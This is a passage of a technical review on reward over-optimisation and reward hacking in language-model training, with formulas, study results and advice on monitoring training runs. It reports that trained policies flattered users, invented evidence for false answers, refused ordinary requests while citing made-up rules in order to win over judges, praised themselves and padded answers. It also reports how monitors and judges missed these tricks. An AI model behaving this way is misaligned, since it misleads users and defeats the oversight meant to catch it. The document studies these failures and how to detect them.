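| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 | 0 |

Under the first rule, even a one percent chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. GRPO passes this incentive on to the policy because, within a group, a wrong guess and an "I don't know" get the same reward and therefore the same advantage, while a right guess gets a higher one.

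In general, if the chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs L points, a guess has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent.

False positives from the scorer lower these thresholds. If the scorer accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 37.5 percent confidence instead of 50 percent. A developer who sets the penalty without measuring the false positive rate will get more guessing than intended.

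Coverage creates the same incentive for each claim. An answer that gets the tower's height wrong earns no less credit than one that leaves it out. If nothing else in the reward penalizes false claims, the policy should always guess. This may be partly why training T-Tech's support agent on coverage alone made it hallucinate more.

Kalai and colleagues focused mainly on the benchmarks developers use to choose between models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They also argue that models start making things up before any reward is involved, because a model learning to predict text can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a general pattern. A better reward can train the model to say it doesn't know the birthday, but can't supply the missing date.

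Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then tested how scoring affects whether a fix looks worthwhile. The fix has a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagree. They tried it on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the fix lowered every model's score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the fix raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

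Telling the models about the penalty wasn't enough to stop them guessing. Without the fix, all four scored below zero when errors cost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better not answering at all. The experiment gave the penalty to already trained models as an instruction and didn't test what they would learn if it were part of training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

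### Rewards learned from what people like

Even if an ordinary reward model predicted people's preferences perfectly, it would still reward a false answer that people liked better than a true one.

Length is a familiar example. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues that used a reward model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The policy learned to write longer but worse answers. The 2026 Scale AI results show that replacing preferences with explicit criteria doesn't necessarily solve this, because a longer answer can meet more presence criteria.

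#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. A sycophantic model pleases users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

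In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It explained in the later account that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the account doesn't include a test that removed only the new reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

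The checks before release didn't stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the new reward did, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to favor the update for the same reason. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when user trials look good.

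#### Evaluators who became easier to fool

Wen and colleagues measured whether training a model on human approval also makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each reading question, the model picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

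| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments before training (%) | Wrong judgments after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, learned from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Reading, learned from judgments of correctness | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They also accepted more wrong answers in that experiment, with their false positive rate rising from 41.0 to 65.1 percent on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The people whose judgments trained this reward had no time limit, so more careful ratings didn't prevent the problem.

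The programming reward shows most clearly that the target was wrong. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which a computer can check exactly. This reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments. It matched human approval about as well as a developer could expect, but the policy learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

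On the reading task, the trained policies invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent arguments for false answers. The models are old and small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the mistakes. But later work found a similar weakness in language-model judges, which were worse at rejecting errors made by stronger models.

Scoring individual claims could prevent some of this, since a scorer that checks each quotation against the passage should reject an invented one. But the criteria can also come from preferences, as AUTORULE's do. If people preferred the longer or more agreeable response in the pairs used to derive the rules, length or agreeableness could become a criterion, and even a perfectly accurate scorer would then reward it.

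## The evidence on over-optimisation

Researchers have measured over-optimisation in ordinary reward models since 2022, and their results give a rough idea of how much a model can be trained on an imperfect reward before the training stops helping. There is less evidence on claim-by-claim rewards, and most of it is indirect.

### The first scaling laws

Measuring over-optimisation properly would take a very large number of costly human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised for the proxy score while recording the gold score.

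They pushed in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, and found a simple formula that fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

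R is the average gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down later. Their values depend on the proxy and the method, so an α from one formula is of little use in the other.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. The KL divergence depends only on n:

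KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2:

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The first 100 samples bring 94 percent of the peak gain, and going well past the peak loses little of it. With these coefficients, best-of-n would lose its whole gain only at 200 billion samples, far more than anyone would draw. The 60,000 row shows the most samples Gao and colleagues tested. They had chosen the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, so its good fit at 60,000 was a real prediction.

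For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at:

d = e^(α/β − 1)

The peak gain is β times that distance, and the gain returns to zero at a distance e (about 2.7) times as large. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and is back to zero at 55 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats, whereas the same proportional change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 to 9.8. A developer who fitted the curve early in a run could therefore badly misjudge when to stop. The formula also can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

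Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a fair measure of optimisation pressure across methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

### What moves the peak

β fell smoothly as the number of parameters in the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

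The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Likewise, Mahmoud and colleagues found that larger policies exploited a weak rubric scorer about as much as a small policy did.

Most training recipes include a KL penalty, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised a policy's proxy score at a given KL without improving its gold score. It only made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

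For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as responses move away from the ones it trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. As selection pushes the proxy score up, the gold score rises by half as much on average and never starts to fall.

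Retraining the proxy on fresh responses addresses this drift. If a developer retrains it in k equal stages and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

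Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed:

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses. The labels cover at most 2M responses, and a share p of them is relevant to any one prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the average.

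The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 percent. Doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats of additional KL. The flawed proxy in the earlier example gained 1.25 standard deviations at 6.25 nats, where the ceiling from the KL term alone is 3.5.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score each proxy could produce grew with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, log M explained 99.0 percent, and √M explained only 80.3 percent, so the exact shape is uncertain. They selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, and the preferences came from a model.

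### What a synthetic gold standard can't measure

Using a gold model to represent what people want makes these experiments affordable. The experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people actually want.

One prompt in the 2022 study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the gold model gave a lower score. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so a curve based on gold scores would count the pothole as an improvement.

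The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues cite this possible correlation as a reason their results might not apply to human judgments. They also warn that their laws may not hold for policies that can actively manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

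### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A developer can skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Claim scores can also be used in this kind of training, as FenCE's were.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in models trained with DPO and two variants. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and varied the limit on how far each model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points, measured by KL divergence. When the limit was loose, the largest model often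 did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which formula describes it.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately and the largest did so least, although policy size had hardly mattered in the earlier study. This is probably because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship between how accurately a model's implied reward ranked the pairs and how good its summaries were. The decline therefore did not show up in the usual training statistics.

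### Rare, enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally gives an extremely high score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the starting model's chance of producing a response with a proxy reward above t is 1/t². One response in a million then scores above 1,000. If the policy is trained to produce such responses one time in a hundred, its average reward rises by about 20, while its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.1 nats. Only one response in a trillion scores above a million, but the policy needs to produce one only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. The policy therefore has to change less when the rewards are more extreme.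 If those rewards are errors, the average proxy reward can rise without limit while the responses get no better, and a KL penalty won't prevent this.

This works only when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker. Independence is a strong assumption, since real scorers often make different mistakes on good and bad responses.

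They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. When they searched for strings that scored unusually well with the larger model, the best one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would take over 13 nats and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. This suggests that the theorem doesn't explain the over-optimisation seen with ordinary reward models.

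Claim-level rewards such as precision, coverage and normalized rubric scores have an advantage here because they lie between 0 and 1, so changing one response in a hundred can't raise the average by more than 0.01. Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent this failure. A raw count of supported claims has weaker protection because only the length of the response limits it. Bounded rewards can still fail badly in other ways. The scorer that credited any response containing "python" gave rewards of only 0 and 1.

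### Errors among the best responses

Training moves a policy toward the responses that the proxy scores highest, so mistakes about those responses should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty β multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is its proxy reward. If r runs evenly from 0 for the lowest-ranked response to 1 for the highest, the responses of the trained policy come from these parts of the ranking:

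| Penalty β | KL (nats) | From the proxy's top tenth (%) | From its bottom tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 63 | Under 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 99 | Almost none |

Once the policy has diverged from the starting model by 1.3 nats, the proxy could order its bottom tenth of responses at random with no noticeable effect. Errors at the top, however, are enough to cause over-optimisation by themselves. Suppose a proxy ranks the worse half of responses correctly and the better half in reverse. As the penalty weakens, the formula gives a win rate against the starting model that rises from 50 to about 63 percent, then falls back toward 50, because the response with the highest proxy reward is only average.

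Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote, with a smaller model scoring each criterion separately. In long medical and financial runs, the quality of policies trained on rubrics written from the prompt alone peaked early and then dropped quickly. This is the clearest evidence that a reward made of separate verdicts can be over-optimised in the usual way.

They also refined some rubrics by comparing two strong responses and adding a criterion that told them apart. For example, one medical rubric gained a criterion requiring the answer to say urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. When they refined rubrics through four such comparisons among varied strong responses, the decline came only late in the run.

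The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2 percent of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3 percent of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as errors, and strong responses can easily tie. If two descriptions of the Eiffel Tower both contain all five required facts, they get the same coverage score even if one is better written or adds a false claim. Refinement raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9 percent. A version that used less varied responses reached 49.2 percent but trained slightly weaker policies, so accuracy on the stronger pairs doesn't fully explain how well the policies performed. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, but scores on two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics followed the same pattern.

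### Collapses in reasoning training

Some of the most severe cases come from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They resemble claim scorers because each step is a statement that can be right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) that used such a model as the final reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent.

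Policies can often earn high step scores without solving the problem. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one policy learned to write a single correct step and stop. Given a problem about a parabola through two points, it wrote only that it would start from those points, and scored 0.98. A scorer trained on human-labeled steps led to reward hacking in every model tested, and adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the hacking.

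Policies also exploited how step scores were combined. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a formula that penalized responses with more steps, so the policy put everything into one very long step. In other runs, the policy ended up giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward rose quickly while the policy repeated itself and its accuracy fell. Tying each step's reward to the final outcome avoided this, so how a reward combines its scores can matter as much as how finely it divides the response.

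*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has the experiment that comes closest to rewarding precision and coverage. It trained a critic and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. When the reward was recall, which corresponds to coverage, the critic made far too many points. F1 worked better at first, but later in training the critic repeated identical points. The reward for matching human critics then rose while the reward for the final outcome fell. A factual reward that counts duplicate claims separately would have the same weakness.

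Judges that score a whole answer can also be over-optimised. Huang and colleagues, who found model-based checkers easier to exploit than rules, tracked their mathematics training runs by having GPT-4o assess responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With a fine-tuned judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the training reward matched GPT-4o's reference reward until about step 450. The two then diverged, and the reference reward fell steeply toward the end. Stopping the run at step 400 would have missed this. The training rewards from the same judge without fine-tuning and from the rule-based checker stayed close to the reference.

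### A gold judge that the policy also fooled

In all of these experiments, the reference is supposed to reveal when the policy is exploiting the proxy, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where it didn't in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference, or gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, trained policies with those judges, and used the gold judge to score the results.

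When judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their training judge while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and led to a higher peak gold score, which matches the 2022 result on proxy size. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and a KL penalty didn't either.

Policies trained with reasoning judges looked far better. Their gold scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rapidly. But when Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from the best-scoring policy, they found that every one refused an ordinary request, citing invented rules, and added text praising the refusal. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

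The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scored the creative writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat the baseline model 89.6 percent of the time, a higher win rate than several much stronger models achieved. Policies trained from two Qwen models didn't do as well, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

The reasoning judges had been trained to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges trained without those examples led to ordinary over-optimisation, in which the gold score fell. Copying the reasoning may have passed on the gold judge's blind spots, so that the same flawed responses scored well with both judges. When the proxy and reference rewards come from similar models, a rise in both doesn't prove that the policy has improved. Reading a few dozen responses would have quickly shown that this policy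 was gaming the judges.

### Do claim-by-claim rewards last longer?

Reward models that score individual claims may be less prone to over-optimisation because each verdict answers a narrow question, a single mistake changes only part of the reward, and the total can't exceed 1. But every extra claim is another chance for an error, the policy often controls how many claims the scorer sees, and good responses tend to get the same score. We can't tell from these arguments alone which effect is larger.

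A direct test would train two policies from the same starting model, with scorers of the same size built from the same labels. One scorer would return a single score and the other would judge claims separately. The experiment would then plot an independent reference reward for both runs. None of the studies closest to the question does this:

| Study | Comparison | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
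| *ScalePRM* | Step scores or one whole-answer score | Step scores reached their maximum in 50 to 100 steps; the whole-answer run collapsed after about 400 | Separate checks of factual claims |
| Liu and colleagues | One score, with or without a rubric | Both over-optimised | Separate verdicts, since the judge still gave one score |
| Zhang and colleagues | Initial or refined rubrics | Refined rubrics lasted longer | A long run with a single score |
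| Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak or strong rubric scorer | The reference reward stalled with the weak scorer and kept pace with the strong one | A run with a single score |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers before and after training on evidence checks | An independent judge's mean label rose | Measurements during the run |

*ScalePRM* (2025) provides the most direct evidence, which suggests that finer scoring is not safer. The policies learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different, already solved problem, which the reward model gave full credit. Such tricks began to work several times sooner against reward models that scored individual steps than against the one that scored the whole answer. However, the runs had no restrictions on format, and a trick this crude would be easy to block.

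Liu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge. This raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policies still over-optimised. Separate verdicts on each criterion might have changed the result. The rubric studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues did use separate verdicts, and they suggest that the quality of the criteria and of the scorer strongly affects how long a run keeps improving. With the weak medical scorer, for instance, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 of 450.

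Results measured only at the end of training can't show when performance peaked. Zhao and colleagues compared answers before and after a run, so their policy could still have been improving at the end or could have already passed its peak. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that an all-or-nothing check preserved general helpfulness better than VeriScore did, but this result has the same problem because the runs stopped early if general ability dropped too far.

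Whether one reward is over-optimised later than another also depends on how progress is measured. Most recent studies plot their results against training steps, but how much a model changes per step depends on the learning rate and batch size. If a model learns slowly from a reward, the reference reward will peak at a later step even if the training reward is no better. Gao and colleagues showed that KL can also be a misleading measure when the methods differ. For a developer, the most useful comparison is how high the reference reward gets before it falls.

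None of these studies fits the 2022 formulas to a claim-level reward or varies the number of claims while holding the scorer fixed. α and β have no established values for precision, coverage or rubric scores, so it isn't possible to calculate in advance how far a policy can safely train on any of these rewards.

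## Watching a training run and deciding whether to keep the result

Without a formula for the safe stopping point, a developer has to find it during the run, using more than the training reward.

### Setting up the measurements

The developer should choose the reference measure before training starts, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever measure makes the finished policy look best. The reference should come from a different model family than the scorer, since the tricks a policy learns can also work on a closely related model. Part of the reference should score answers without the rubric or claim list, because a reference that applies the same criteria as the reward has the same omissions.

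The developer then uses this measure to score the policy's own answers to the same prompts at regular intervals, starting before training. Mahmoud and colleagues computed HealthBench scores every 50 steps on 1,000 prompts. Their more frequent checks with the three panel judges took about 18,000 calls over a run of 475 steps. The training scorer judged about a million answers in that time, so the panel made less than 2 percent as many calls, though to more expensive models.

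Plotting the reference beside the training reward shows when the two separate. In the medical run with the weak scorer, the training reward rose to the end while the reference measures did this:

| Step | Panel's reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.280 |
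| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 |

Such scores are noisy. The panel's reward dipped at step 300 and recovered by step 350. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.023, which is more than the decline from step 250 to step 450. Comparing each prompt's reward across checkpoints reduces the noise, but one bad checkpoint still isn't a good reason to stop training.

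A simple rule is to save every checkpoint and stop training once the reference score has gone 100 steps without a new high. On the HealthBench scores, this rule would have ended the run at step 300 and kept the checkpoint from step 200. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Response length, claims per response and false claims per response help to explain why the curves separate:

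| Change during training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More claims, same share of them false | Padding, with more false claims in total |
| Fewer claims, higher precision | Retreat to a few safe facts |
| Longer responses, same number of claims | Repetition or filler |
| Higher training reward, no change in these counts | Better answers, or wording that the scorer wrongly credits |

The number of false claims matters as well as the share. If descriptions of the Eiffel Tower grow from four claims, one of them false, to twelve claims, three of them false, precision stays at 0.75 but the reader gets three times as many false claims.

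Averaging over different prompts can hide this. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their prompts, higher rubric scores seemed unrelated to false claims, or even associated with fewer of them. Hard prompts had both lower scores and more errors, which masked the effect of training. False claims rose with rubric scores only when they compared each prompt with itself over time.

The developer should also read some answers at every checkpoint. If a new trick appears in 10 percent of answers, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including it.

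### How many verdicts to check by hand

The reference measure is often a model too, so people need to check some verdicts themselves. The number needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an error rate of 5 percent and a margin of 2 points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 verdicts.

| Expected error rate | Margin | Verdicts to check |
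|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 456 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,825 |
| 10% | 2 points | 864 |
| 20% | 5 points | 246 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many verdicts. With 456 verdicts at each of two checkpoints, a rise from 5 to 10 percent would be very unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 5 to 7 percent could be.

Those 456 verdicts must all be on claims that deserve rejection, because a false positive rate covers only such claims. If one claim in ten deserves rejection, finding 456 of them means checking about 4,560 verdicts. It takes less work to sample 456 claims that the scorer credited and count how many didn't deserve credit. This measures the share of credit that is undeserved, which depends on the quality of the answers as well as on the scorer.

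The formula also assumes the errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on eight responses to the same prompt, though prompt difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 456 verdicts from 57 prompts give only as much information as about 97 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2 points to more than 4. Taking one verdict from each of 456 prompts avoids the problem.

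At two minutes per verdict, checking 456 by hand takes about 15 hours. A developer can do this at the start and end of a run, and again when the curves separate, and use a model to check verdicts in between. The hand-checked verdicts then show how far to trust the model. UK AISI took this approach with the monitor in its security tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. It treats the cheating rates measured with the monitor as lower bounds.

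### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

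Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

Here ℓ_rubric is an answer's average log probability per token when the policy is given the rubric, and ℓ_prompt is the same average when it is given only the prompt. The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

Suppose ℓ_rubric averages −0.5 and ℓ_prompt averages −0.9. The gap, ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric, is −0.4, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely when the rubric is in the policy's context. If training raises ℓ_prompt to −0.6 and leaves ℓ_rubric unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1.

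This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In medicine they were, even before training. The panel gave the untrained model a reward of 0.75 when it had the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak scorer never got above 0.38 without it. The rubric-guided answers also stayed good throughout that run. There is no particular reason why learning to exploit the scorer's mistakes would move a policy toward these answers.

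In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak scorers, the gap narrowed until partway through training, then stalled or widened. In the medical run, it was narrowest at step 250, when the panel's reward also peaked. The training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it never gave a reason to stop early.

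The exact match at step 250 was partly luck, because the panel's reward was almost the same at step 350. With larger policies trained on the same medical prompts, the two peaks coincided for the 14-billion-parameter model and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter one. Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward, on a scale of 100, while choosing by the training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. This improvement is small next to the 13 points that the 7-billion-parameter policy gained over the run.

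Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak scorer and 2.8 times with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak scorer.

The evidence covers only medicine and science, one family of policies, and one random seed per setting. The gap can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong scorer, it kept closing until the end, although judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model. Measuring the gap requires a list of criteria to show the policy, so the method doesn't directly apply to a reward based on the precision of whatever claims the policy makes.

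### Looking for tricks in the outputs

Falling quality doesn't reveal what the policy has learned to do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an auditing agent to identify this from the training logs. To test the agent on runs with a known flaw in the reward, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rubric judge and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response showed one chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

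The agent sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the trick is, writes code to count it, and then narrows down when it began. Wang and colleagues compared its estimates with a reference date, the step at which the bonus was inflating the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also tested a simpler monitor that reads the policy's reasoning in one response at a time:

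| Task and rewarded feature | Reference step | Agent's estimate | Reasoning monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

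The agent flagged hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit grew slowly and the starting point depends on the threshold. General coding agents also found the hacking in every run but usually dated it less accurately. The reasoning monitor missed it in half the runs, probably because a polite phrase looks harmless until it appears in most responses.

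This test was easier than a real run, which may have several overlapping tricks. It also covered only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The onset times are still useful for planning. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge on both tasks, probably because it rarely accompanied good answers early in training. Seeing none in the first 100 steps would therefore have been little reassurance.

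General benchmarks can miss the damage too. On the instruction task, the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. Yet the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5.

Comparing responses also helps detect hacks by coding agents. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector whose macro-F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it was given ten attempts together. But it scored only between 0.0 and 0.4 on semantic hacks, which can be recognized only by understanding the intent of the task. Padding an answer with irrelevant facts is closer to a semantic hack than to editing a test file.

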